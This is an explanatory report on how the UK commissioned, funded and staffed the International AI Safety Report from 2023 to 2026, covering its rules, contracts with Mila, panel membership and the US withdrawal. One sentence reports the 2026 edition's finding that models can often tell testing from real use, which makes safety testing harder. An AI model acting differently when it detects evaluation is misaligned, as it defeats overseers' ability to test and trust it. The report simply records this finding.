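# UK funding and secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, 2023–2026

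## How the UK commissioned the Report and set its rules, November 2023 to February 2024

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. The UK government commissioned it in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting of governments, AI companies and academics at Bletchley Park in England. Researchers write the Report, government nominees comment on drafts, and the Chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the final decisions on the text. Ministers wanted the Report to give international talks on AI a common body of evidence, so it matters who pays for it and who can change its wording.

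The government first announced the Report as a "State of the Science" Report. In 2024 it became the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and later editions are titled the International AI Safety Report.

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and was its scientific director in 2023, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*. The UK later signed contracts with Mila to hire the Report's writers. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page now lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

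The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry created in 2023, commissioned the Report for the UK. The secretariat, the staff who organise the Report's production, works in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safer. AISI is not a regulator and does not decide whether companies may release models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. In the UK government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, technology secretary Peter Kyle promised that the institute's work would stay the same, although the government also ruled out any focus on bias or freedom of speech.

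In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government announced that it would break up DSIT (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). A minister told the House of Lords that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

### From a speech to a commission

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, proposed the Report on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He wanted the countries and organisations at the summit to nominate a "truly global expert panel", which would publish a report on the state of AI science. On 2 November he told delegates that everyone had agreed to this idea, that every country would nominate experts, and that Bengio would chair the production of the first report (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at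 the AI Safety Summit*).

As chair of the summit, the UK government set out the terms that day in a short statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Under those terms, a group of AI academics supports Bengio in the work, and the panel of government nominees only advises. The nominees' role had changed within a week from publishing the report to commenting on it.

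In the statement, the UK commissioned Bengio and agreed to "stand up the Secretariat" for him and the panel. The statement limited the Report to summarising the best existing research on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and pointing out where more research was needed. The Report would not produce new material or make policy or regulatory recommendations. Bengio had to publish it before the next AI Safety Summit, which South Korea was to host about six months later.

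The other countries at Bletchley promised much less. They agreed to support the development of an "international, independent and inclusive" report, but the statement has no details of the staff or money this would involve. It also has no definition of "independent", which a reader in 2023 could have taken to mean independent of AI companies, of governments in general, or of the government commissioning the report.

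The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) names DSIT as the department that commissioned Bengio. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that launched the institute, the government assigned the secretariat to AISI and said it expected AISI's own research to inform the Report. AISI would therefore organise a review of the research literature while contributing to that literature. This overlap need not distort the Report, since the Chair chooses what to cite, but a secretariat without a research programme would not have it.

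Bengio also had a connection to AISI through its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government had announced in April 2023. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists him as a member of the Taskforce's advisory board, which the government kept on to advise AISI.

### The comparison with the climate panel

In both speeches, Sunak cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his inspiration. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988 to give policymakers regular assessments of climate science. The IPCC calls its assessments policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, which is similar to the rule the UK set for the Report. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio also describes the Report as inspired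 by the IPCC.

The two part ways over who signs off the text. In a factsheet on the subject, the IPCC (2024) distinguishes three levels of government endorsement:

- Governments *approve* a Summary for Policymakers. They go through it line by line, in discussion with the scientists who drafted it, until the participating countries agree.
- They *adopt* a synthesis report, which means a discussion section by section.
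- They *accept* the long underlying report. Here they agree that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, and they do not debate the wording.

Governments therefore vet the IPCC's summaries rather than its full text. The scientists take part in that session to make sure that no change to a summary contradicts the chapters behind it. Changes to a summary can still affect the chapters, because the authors may edit them after acceptance to keep them consistent with the summary.

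The Report has no equivalent of any of the three. Government nominees read and comment on drafts, and then the Chair decides. The nominees do not vote on the result or endorse it.

Kari De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that approving the summaries makes the IPCC's member states active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of its content. A government that has argued over every line of a summary will find it awkward to disown it later. The governments on the Report's panel sign nothing, so they stay free to ignore it. But no government can block a sentence in the Report, and skipping approval probably also makes it faster to produce. The UK wanted a first publication in the spring of 2024, and thirty delegations would probably not have agreed a text line by line in that time.

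The Report also differs from the IPCC in who runs it, though ministers put less emphasis on this. The Report's secretariat is inside the government of one participating country, whereas the IPCC belongs jointly to its member governments and has its secretariat at the World Meteorological Organization in Geneva.

### The rules of 1 February 2024

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of 33 numbered paragraphs, sets out detailed rules. They apply only to the first two publications, which the government scheduled for the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The rules were supposed to be reviewed and updated before any later report.

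The Chair holds most of the formal power, with "ultimate responsibility" for the Report and final authority over its scope, the membership of the writing group, and its content, including the wording of the final version. The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers to guide them. All these contributors are named in print and share the credit.

The secretariat makes no final decisions, but it is involved in nearly every stage. Its staff administer the recruitment of writers and advise the Chair on whom to choose. They work with the participating countries to form the Expert Advisory Panel, convene its meetings, collate its comments and coordinate the edits that follow. They also advise the Chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience and, more broadly, "in all their duties". This leaves them a lot of discretion. Turning the panel's comments into proposed edits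 gives them some influence over which comments the Chair considers most carefully, and the rules set no limit on that influence beyond the Chair's own attention.

The Expert Advisory Panel advises on content, and its members give feedback on drafts. It should meet at least twice during the development of each report, with the Chair presiding. If members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to consensus. If that fails, the Chair makes a final decision on the substance. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have the differing view noted in the Report, as a footnote or in an appendix. Only panel members have this option, not writers or senior advisers.

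The British state owns the copyright in the first two publications, under the formula "UK Crown Copyright and Crown owned copyright". The first term covers work that civil servants produce in the course of their duties, and the second covers work whose rights outside authors have transferred to the Crown. Ownership determines who may license copies and translations, but it gives the UK no power over the wording, which the Chair controls. Crown ownership is still slightly odd for a document that thirty countries were supposed to regard as theirs.

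The government also set standards for the Report. Contributors' interests and sources should be transparent. The Report should state clearly where experts agree and explain the reasons for any disagreement. Because the field moves fast, writers may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed. The process should be "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality and security classification.

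The document has no procedure for appointing or replacing a Chair, so that power stayed by default with the UK government, which had appointed the first one. It does not require publication of the panel's comments or the edits that the secretariat coordinated, so outsiders can see a dispute only if a panel member asks for a footnote. It also has no rule on whether UK ministers have a right to clear the text. The Chair's final authority over content implies that they do not, but the government did not spell this out. The later editions and contracts are needed to judge whether these arrangements made the Report independent of its funder.

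### One disputed sentence

Suppose the writers draft the sentence "Once a developer has released a model's weights, no one can reliably withdraw them." (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.) Country A, which is promoting open models, thinks the sentence is alarmist, while Country B thinks it is too weak.

1. The secretariat convenes the panel, and the nominees of A and B object in opposite directions, with the Chair presiding.
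2. The secretariat collates the objections with everyone else's comments and coordinates a revision. Its staff might suggest adding a clause on the benefits of open release, and they might also suggest plainer wording for officials.
3. The Chair and the secretariat try the revision on both nominees. B accepts it and A does not.
4. The Chair decides. He can keep the original sentence, take the revision, or cut the point altogether, and neither country can stop him.
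5. The near-final text goes to the panel. A's nominee still disagrees and takes up the offer of a footnote.
6. The Report comes out with the Chair's sentence in the body and A's objection beneath it.

The Report keeps the sentence and shows the disagreement in a footnote. In an IPCC summary, A's delegation could keep objecting during the session until all the governments accepted the wording, which would probably be softer and have no footnote.

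UK officials run steps 2 and 3 alongside the Chair. The UK also has its own nominee on the panel, who can object just as A or B can. Under the rules, the UK cannot overrule the Chair at step 4.

### The first Expert Advisory Panel

The government announced the panel on the same day as the rules, while Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, was visiting Bengio at Mila. The panel had 32 members, one each from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The November statement lists only 29 countries and the EU as represented at Bletchley. The thirtieth country was probably New Zealand, which is not on that list, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, lists it as a member.

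Each government chose its own nominee. The rules did not require nominees to have any particular expertise, and neither the Chair nor the UK could veto a nominee, so the group was mixed. *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* (Landi, 2024) lists several of the first members. The UK sent Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, and the United States sent Saif Khan, a senior adviser in its commerce department. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony, and the UN nominated its technology envoy, Amandeep Gill. The rules did not distinguish between members who could speak for a government and those who were there more as scientists or, in Kitano's case, as an executive. Membership was also meant to change, with a review after each AI Safety Summit.

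The UK government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, quotes Bengio as promising that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement on AI risk, "will all have a hand in its writing". This overstated their role, because the rules published that same day let the countries comment on the report but left the writing to people Bengio would choose.

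The panel first met around the time it was announced. Ian Hogarth (2024), the chair of AISI, wrote in *Third progress report* on 5 February that the panel had met the previous week, and he confirmed that AISI was providing the secretariat.

### No stated budget

By then the UK had named a Chair, assigned staff, formed a panel and fixed a timetable, but it had not published a cost. The November statement, AISI's founding policy paper, the February rules and the accompanying press release include no budget for the Report.

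The junior minister Paul Scully (2023) described the commission and the panel in a written statement to Parliament on 9 November. He gave sums for other AI projects, including £118 million for skills and £80 million for a joint programme with other donors on AI for development, but gave no figure for the Report.

The closest available figure is the funding for AISI as a whole. In the policy paper, the government cited an initial £100 million for the Taskforce and promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute continued to show that it needed the money. The secretariat's salaries presumably came out of that funding, but the government gave no breakdown and did not disclose whether the Chair and the writers would be paid, or by whom. The first public figures came later, with the contracts between DSIT and Mila.

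## The interim and first full reports, and the first contract, 2024 to January 2025

The writers had three and a half months to produce an interim report for the AI Seoul Summit after the UK government set the rules on 1 February 2024. The government published it on 17 May, a few days before the summit. The full report was originally due by the end of 2024. It came out about a month late, on 29 January 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February.

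The interim and first full reports summarise research on what general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks) can do, what risks it creates and which technical methods might reduce those risks. They sort the risks into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (bias, unreliable answers, a possible future loss of human control) and systemic effects (job losses, market concentration, energy use). Both state that experts disagree sharply about how fast AI will advance, and that all existing safety methods have serious limitations. They do not recommend policies.

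### The interim report

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) credits 75 experts besides Bengio: 32 panel members, 16 writers, 26 senior advisers and a scientific lead, Sören Mindermann of Mila. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, was the lead writer. Most of the other writers worked at universities, research institutes or non-profits, and none of the writers listed a leading AI developer or a government department as an affiliation.

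According to Bengio's foreword, the panel's members first helped to shape the scope and later gave feedback on the full draft. On the UK government's web page for the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, officials wrote that the panel had "overseen" the work, which overstates its role because it could only advise.

Bengio wrote in a closing note that he had excluded private-sector input to avoid conflicts of interest and had taken input from only a few civil society organisations. The secretariat thanked five UK-based organisations for their help and comments, including AISI, which also hosted the secretariat. The acknowledgement does not specify what AISI's researchers asked for or whether the writers agreed.

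AISI also counted the interim report among its achievements. Its *Fourth progress report*, published the week after the interim report, presented it as "Product 3", after the institute's tests of AI models and its testing software.

None of this shows that AISI steered the text. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the UK government's agreement to give the writers "complete independence" had been important to him, and he repeated the sentence in the full report. He did not say what form the agreement took.

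### Two notes from Ireland

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" for the panel's unresolved objections. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a public research funder, was the only one of the 32 members to use it, and he left two notes.

In his first note, Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He wrote that the text acknowledged that the future of AI was open, but readers could still conclude that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did. He thought this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

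In his second note, he asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, and to cover regulatory approaches alongside technical fixes. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments carried out before anyone develops or deploys an AI system, and called the absence of these assessments from the report "a significant omission".

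Seoighe objected to tone and scope but did not dispute any particular finding. His request on regulation was also hard to meet because the UK's terms ruled out policy recommendations. The writers could have described regulations without recommending any, but they chose to stick to technical methods.

The full report's contents list has no section for differing views, even though Seoighe was still Ireland's nominee. Members could also ask for a footnote, so the missing section does not prove that they were all satisfied. The contributors wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". Seoighe may have had some effect on the tone, since the full report has a new passage near the front about how AI helps people and organisations in most of its uses. The report still has no section on human rights assessments.

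### What changed in the full report

The full report was a much bigger project. The figures below come from the contributor lists and contents pages of the two publications.

| | Interim report | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, including the lead writer | 16 | 29 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Panel members | 32 | 33 |
| Civil society organisations credited with comments | 4 | 19 |
| Companies credited with comments | 0 | 14 |
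| Page on which the conclusion begins | 83 | 214 |

The UK government counts 96 experts, this time including Bengio. The extra panel member came from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does economic and policy research. The UK also replaced its nominee, Angela McLean, with Chris Johnson, DSIT's chief scientific adviser. Johnson had no more power than any other member, but the UK's nominee was now an official of the department that had commissioned the Report.

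Governments and international organisations nominated only the 33 panel members, while Bengio was responsible for choosing the writers and senior advisers. The launch publicity blurred this distinction, and readers could easily have taken the writers for national delegates. The UK government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, referred to 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries" and three international organisations. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) gives the correct total, 96, but also describes all of them as nominees.

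The biggest change in procedure was the outside review. In his May 2024 note, Bengio had invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next version, because companies were driving much of the progress in AI and publishing research on its risks. The full report lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu among its reviewers, but not OpenAI.

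The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It also says that the secretariat organised a review and that Bengio and the writers included feedback "where needed". Bengio thanked the company and civil society reviewers for making the report more comprehensive, so outsiders did influence the content. It would have been more accurate for the government to claim only that outsiders did not control it. The report names the reviewers but does not include their comments, so readers cannot trace any passage back to a company or a government.

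In its list of staff, the interim report names one person at Mila and otherwise credits a "UK Government Secretariat", while the full report names eight people at AISI and two at Mila. The secretariat also thanked Geoffrey Irving, a research director at AISI, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a former AI adviser to the technology secretary, for their support and comments. People with close ties to the UK government could therefore comment outside the panel, as could the other outside experts whom the secretariat thanked.

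The writers added a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and gave more space to gaps in the evidence and to problems facing policymakers. They stopped including new research on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced test results for o3, a model that did far better than earlier ones on hard programming, mathematics and science problems. Bengio added a note about o3 at the front and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since the writers finished. He could do this quickly because no government had to approve the text.

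Both publications have numbers in DSIT's research series and carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported the work.

### The £200,000 contract

DSIT concluded the first published contract for the Report on 16 August 2024, between the publication of the interim and first full reports. In a notice released that day, the UK government named Mila as the supplier and gave the value as £200,000 excluding VAT. The contract covered the final report and an interim one. Officials listed price as the award criterion but had received only one tender.

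DSIT gave Mila the contract by direct award, without a competition. It cited regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, on the basis that competition was "absent for technical reasons". It wrote that only Mila could supply the services but did not explain the technical reasons. Elsewhere on the form, officials selected the option for purchases outside the regulations, which conflicts with the first entry because such purchases would not need an exemption. This was probably a mistake in filling in the form, but it leaves the legal basis unclear.

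DSIT gave a better explanation with the next contract, worth £720,000. Its *International Resource* (2025) argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as Chair, and that hiring them through his institute, Mila, would create a direct link. If officials reasoned the same way in 2024, they chose Mila because Bengio was Chair. Ministers had picked him in November 2023 without advertising for a supplier.

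The 2024 notice does not break down the £200,000. Divided equally among the 29 writers and the scientific lead, it would be less than £7,000 each, far less than a salary for work that ran over many months. The full cost of the two publications was higher, because the contract does not cover the AISI staff in the secretariat, and DSIT may have had other expenses that it did not itemise.

The date is also odd, because DSIT concluded the contract three months after the interim report was published. Mila was certainly involved in that report, since Mindermann and a member of the secretariat worked there, and DSIT later wrote that both reports had been delivered with Mila. The institute may have done the earlier work under an unpublished agreement, or it may have started without a contract and received the money afterwards. Officials may also have described the whole project in the notice while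 paying only for the second half.

No known earlier contract notice settles this. DSIT does not name Mila in its list of payments above £25,000 for May 2024, the month of the interim report. It lists eight payments by AISI but withholds the supplier's name for six of them. One of the six, for £199,405, was made the day before the report came out. That is close to the value of the August contract, but AISI was paying other research suppliers from the same budget line that month, and nothing connects the payment to Mila. DSIT could also have paid Mila in another month.

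There is no known freedom-of-information reply on the cost of the Report. The closest is DSIT's *Response* (2024), which puts the department's spending on the Bletchley Park summit at £27.7 million. The Mila contract is worth less than one per cent of that. DSIT gave only a total for the summit, so it is unclear whether the figure includes any early work on the Report.

### A new government and an open-ended promise

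The Report continued after Sunak's government, which had commissioned it, lost the July 2024 general election to Labour. DSIT awarded the Mila contract about six weeks after the election, under the new ministers, and Bengio stayed on as Chair.

On the day of publication, technology secretary Kyle (2025) sent the full report to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. His letter began with Labour's plans to use AI for economic growth. He then said the Report fulfilled what 30 nations had agreed at Bletchley Park, and noted that the UK had commissioned it and provided the secretariat. He had also written a joint foreword with Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, promising to "maintain the momentum" of the project. His predecessor, Michelle Donelan, and a South Korean minister had written the forewords to the interim report, so each edition had the backing of the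 UK and the country hosting the next summit.

In the notes at the end of the January press release, the new UK government also promised to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". Bengio would continue as Chair for 2025. The government added on the report's web page that it had agreed this with the participating countries.

Officials said that discussions around the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the Network of AI Safety Institutes would inform the choice of a home for the Report. They also mentioned "other forums" and consultations with stakeholders. The Compact is an agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted in September 2024. A home at the UN would have opened the Report to nearly every country, whereas the Network was a small group of specialist government bodies similar to AISI, in which the UK already had a leading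 role.

The government set no deadline for the move, did not define "suitable", and did not name a body that would make the decision. It also made no promise about future funding. The secretariat would stay in London until the countries agreed on another location.

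## The second edition, its larger budget and the loss of US backing, February 2025 to February 2026

The UK had promised to keep running the secretariat, so it also had to find writers for a second edition. In spring 2025, DSIT agreed to pay Mila £720,000 for this work, 3.6 times the value of the first contract.

DSIT announced the award on 23 April 2025 and confirmed it on 19 May in a notice that estimated the contract would run from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. Work on the edition began months before the contract's estimated start. The 2026 edition lists two advisers to the Chair, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, whose planning roles started in February 2025. It is unclear who paid them before June.

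### What the £720,000 bought

Most of the money was presumably for people's time. DSIT wrote that AISI needed an outside organisation to find, hire and pay the specialists who would write the Report, along with designers, language reviewers, proofreaders and a copyeditor. The notice gives no breakdown of the money between these roles. If the 33 writers credited in the 2026 edition had shared all of it equally, each would have received about £22,000. The real average must be lower because the designers and editors needed paying too. Nearly all the writers list an affiliation with another organisation, so most of them probably worked on the Report part-time.

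DSIT again chose Mila by direct award, on two legal grounds. The first was that the contract extended or partly replaced services Mila already provided, which is easy to accept because Mila had worked on both earlier publications. The second was that, for technical reasons, only Mila could do the work. This ground needed more justification, and DSIT gave two arguments for it.

DSIT argued first that only a contract with "Yoshua's organisation" would tie the writers directly to the Chair. This is partly right, since a writer on DSIT's payroll would have had to satisfy a government employer as well as the Chair. But the Chair's powers did not depend on who paid the writers, and a university could presumably have hired people on his instructions. Bengio's link to Mila was also looser than the notice suggests. DSIT called him Mila's director, but by October 2025 his own office was describing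 him as scientific director of LawZero and scientific adviser to Mila.

DSIT also argued that Mila had the largest concentration of academic deep learning researchers and the specialist knowledge to recruit experts. The number of researchers at Mila seems to have mattered little, since only one of the 33 writers, Shalaleh Rismani, lists Mila as an affiliation. Mila's main job was to recruit and pay people who worked elsewhere. A more practical reason for choosing Mila again is that it had done this job before and the next summit was less than a year away.

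### The terms of Bengio's appointment

The April notice is also the clearest public statement of Bengio's position. DSIT described him as a "direct Ministerial Appointment" as Chair for 2024/2025, meaning that ministers chose him themselves. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had agreed to extend the appointment by 12 months so that Bengio could deliver the 2025/2026 edition. The notice omits when the 12 months began and whether the Chair is paid.

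Most of the duties it lists match the 2024 rules, but DSIT also expected Bengio to lead in promoting the Report to policymakers, at conferences and in the media.

The rules may not have changed, although the government had promised to review them. The UK government's web page on the panel still linked to them in July 2025, and the page's change log records only a new list of panel members.

### Published spending so far

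DSIT bought the translations separately from Acolad UK, a translation company, for up to £62,820 (DSIT, 2025). It used a framework agreement, which allows a public body to order from suppliers that have already been approved. The contract ran from 18 September 2025 to 27 February 2026, a period that included the edition's publication. DSIT's notice does not list the languages.

With the £200,000 contract that the UK government published in 2024, this makes three known contracts:

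| Contract | Supplier | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Interim and first full reports | Mila | £200,000 |
| Second edition | Mila | £720,000 |
| Translation of the second edition | Acolad UK | £62,820 |
| **Total found so far** | | **£982,820** |

The £982,820 is less than the Report's full cost. The largest omission is probably the pay of the secretariat's staff in AISI. The 2026 edition names nine of them, but their salaries and hours are not public. As an illustration, nine full-time staff costing £60,000 a year each would cost £1.08 million over two years, more than the three contracts combined.

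The edition also lists five secretariat staff at Mila, up from two in the first full report. The £720,000 may cover them, since DSIT allowed for "other personnel", but the examples it gave were designers and editors rather than administrators.

No contract for the Report's website or events is known. The Mila contract covers graphic design, and other costs may be in small purchases or in wider contracts that do not mention the Report. The UK total excludes any money from Canada, other governments or foundations, as well as work that other organisations paid for themselves. For example, the 2026 edition drew on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for its scenarios and forecasts.

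The AI Security Institute (AISI), which hosts the project, puts its own funding at £66 million per financial year. The two contracts for the second edition total £782,820, or about 1.2 per cent of that, though it is not clear whether DSIT paid for them out of AISI's budget. HM Treasury has since promised an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

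The Report also seems to have become less prominent among AISI's achievements. In 2024, AISI presented the interim report as one of its products. The AISI section of DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) highlights the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers AISI's own research, but does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

### Two Key Updates

In 2025 the Report's team published two Key Updates, short reports on the most important developments between full editions. The team was trying a more regular way to cover these than the last-minute note on o3.

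The UK government published the first update in October 2025. Bengio wrote in the foreword that one publication a year was not enough, because important changes in AI could happen within months, sometimes weeks. The update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Even in this format, one figure was out of date by the day of publication. The update reported that the best AI systems could solve over 60 per cent of the problems in a set of real software engineering tasks, but the figure had by then passed 70 per cent, according to the Chair's office in PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The press release lists one media contact at Mila and one at DSIT, so the UK department was still involved in publicity for the Chair's work.

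The second Key Update followed in November and covered technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk. The UK government published it in DSIT's research series, as it had the first.

Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of both updates and the full edition, and both updates came out during the Mila contract. The £720,000 therefore probably paid for the updates too, although DSIT mentions only the main Report in its notices.

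The updates were quicker to produce partly because fewer people worked on them. The first lists 18 writers and the second 13. The panel gave technical feedback on both, but outside review seems to have been much lighter than for a full edition. The acknowledgements name five outside experts who commented on the first update and three who commented on the second, and neither update lists any companies or civil society organisations as reviewers. Lighter review seems reasonable for a short paper that could be out of date within weeks, but it meant fewer people had a chance to catch mistakes.

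### The edition of 3 February 2026

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. It reports that AI capabilities have kept improving, particularly in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, and that safety testing before release has become harder because models can often distinguish testing from real use.

The second edition is shorter than the first, with its conclusion starting on page 146 rather than page 214. This is largely because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 report had covered.

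Bengio wrote that he made this change after extensive consultation. He thought rigorous analysis was especially useful where uncertainty was high, and he wanted to complement other efforts, including the UN Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly had created in August 2025. AISI had also dropped bias from its focus when it changed its name a year earlier, but there is no evidence that one decision caused the other.

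The team had a new structure, with two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a wider writing group of 24. Clare worked independently and Prunkl was at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Nicole Wheeler, a member of the writing group, worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder sponsored by DSIT. The number of senior advisers fell from 32 to 24.

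The second edition credits 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies with reviewing its drafts, up from 19 and 14 in the 2025 report. The companies include OpenAI, which was missing from the 2025 list, but no Chinese AI developer. The 2025 list had included one, Zhipu. Five of the civil society organisations, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, were not fully external because they also had staff among the writers.

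The UK's formal role appears largely unchanged. The British state owns the copyright, and the contact for questions is still a DSIT email address that uses the Report's 2023 name, "State of the Science". PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes AISI's secretariat as providing "operational support". The 2024 rules described a broader role, which included advising the Chair on every part of his job.

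As usual, the UK and the host of the next summit each contributed a foreword. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, wrote the British one, whereas the technology secretary had written or co-written the previous two. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to call for responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power and data. These calls are close to policy positions, which the Report itself has to avoid, but a minister's foreword is not part of the scientific text.

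### Who was on the panel

The Expert Advisory Panel changed less than the publicity might suggest, and the various counts are easy to confuse. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed the summit declaration, according to the Australian Government. The UK's statement on the Report from the same summit lists 29 countries and the EU. The panel has always been slightly different from both groups:

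| | Countries | International bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel, February 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
| First full report, January 2025 | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33 |
| Published list, July 2025 | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33 |
| Second edition, February 2026 | 29 | EU, UN, OECD | 32 |

The July 2025 total includes two empty seats, because the UK government was still waiting for nominations from Australia and the Philippines. The US had filled its seat with Abby Warren, a lawyer in the Commerce Department, which had also supplied the first American nominee. Panel members comment on the draft and, according to the government's notice, will also promote the Report's findings in their own countries.

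Both Key Updates gave the number of countries as 30. The 2026 edition lists 29, and the missing country is the United States. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), on Bengio's website, also gives the number as 29. So the US seems to have left the list between late November 2025 and the start of February 2026.

The press materials did not draw attention to this change, which readers could find only by comparing the new panel list with the earlier ones. The press release for the 2026 edition refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". That is accurate, because 29 countries and three organisations make 32, but a reader could easily take it to mean more than 30 countries. The new edition also lists the panel by country and leaves the nominees' names to a website, whereas the first two publications printed the names.

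### The US refusal

Bengio confirmed to TIME that the US had declined to sign the final version of the Report, though it had given feedback on earlier ones. TIME reported this on the day the Report was published.

"Sign" is a slightly puzzling word here, since no government signs the Report. The edition states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Report nor the panel endorses any policy. The US probably withheld its name from the list of countries. The refusal is more striking because being listed would have committed the US to very little.

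It is not known why the US did not back the second edition. It may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been pulling back from international projects in general. TIME noted that the US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, and the Commerce Department did not respond to the magazine's questions. The timing makes the general pullback seem more likely to me, but nobody outside the process has seen the American comments on the drafts.

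If the US objected to the content, its nominee could have asked for a dissenting note, as Ireland's did in 2024. The contents list of the 2026 edition has no section for differing views. Readers could have learned from a note which findings the US disputed, which they cannot learn from its absence from the list of backing countries.

The refusal had little practical effect on the edition. The UK contracts with Mila did not depend on American support. Nine of the 33 writers listed affiliations with American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts.

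The political loss was larger, because ministers had wanted the Report to give governments a common body of evidence, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, no longer backed it. China stayed on the panel. Bengio told TIME that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

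## Independence from the funder and the search for a permanent host, up to December 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that its writers, led by the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, "jointly had full discretion" over its content. That statement covers the text, but a funder can also influence a report by choosing who runs it or deciding whether there will be another. Who pays, who appoints, who edits and who can veto are therefore separate questions. There is no known published audit of the Report's independence from the UK government, so the answers are inferred from the rules, the contracts and the lists of contributors.

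### Money and appointments

The UK is the only government known to have paid for the Report, and it has not publicly committed to funding future editions. Its second contract with Mila was due to last just under ten months, according to Find a Tender. Each new edition therefore needs a new spending decision, and ministers who disliked the last one could decline to commission the next. This is probably the UK's strongest form of influence, but it is crude because it affects whether the Report exists rather than how it is worded. There is no evidence that anyone has threatened to use it.

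The writers are fairly well protected from DSIT's influence. Mila hires them, and most seem to have other jobs, so few are likely to depend on DSIT for their income.

Ministers appointed Bengio and extended his term by 12 months, but he chooses the writers. The UK influences that choice indirectly, through the secretariat's advice. About a third of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition list a UK-based organisation. The secretariat may have contributed to this, but the UK also has an unusual number of AI safety groups, so the share is weak evidence of government influence.

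Bengio is also harder to pressure than most appointees, because he would keep his professorship and his position at LawZero if ministers replaced him as Chair.

### Editing and vetoes

The 2024 rules gave the Chair the final say on wording, but they formally covered only the first two publications. When DSIT described Bengio's job in April 2025, it listed deciding the final scope, selecting writers, managing the drafting and reviewing the Report, but not the final decision on wording. Officials were probably summarising his role rather than removing a power, since the 2026 edition still gives the Chair "ultimate responsibility". Even so, the clearest written guarantee of his control dates from February 2024, and the UK wrote it alone.

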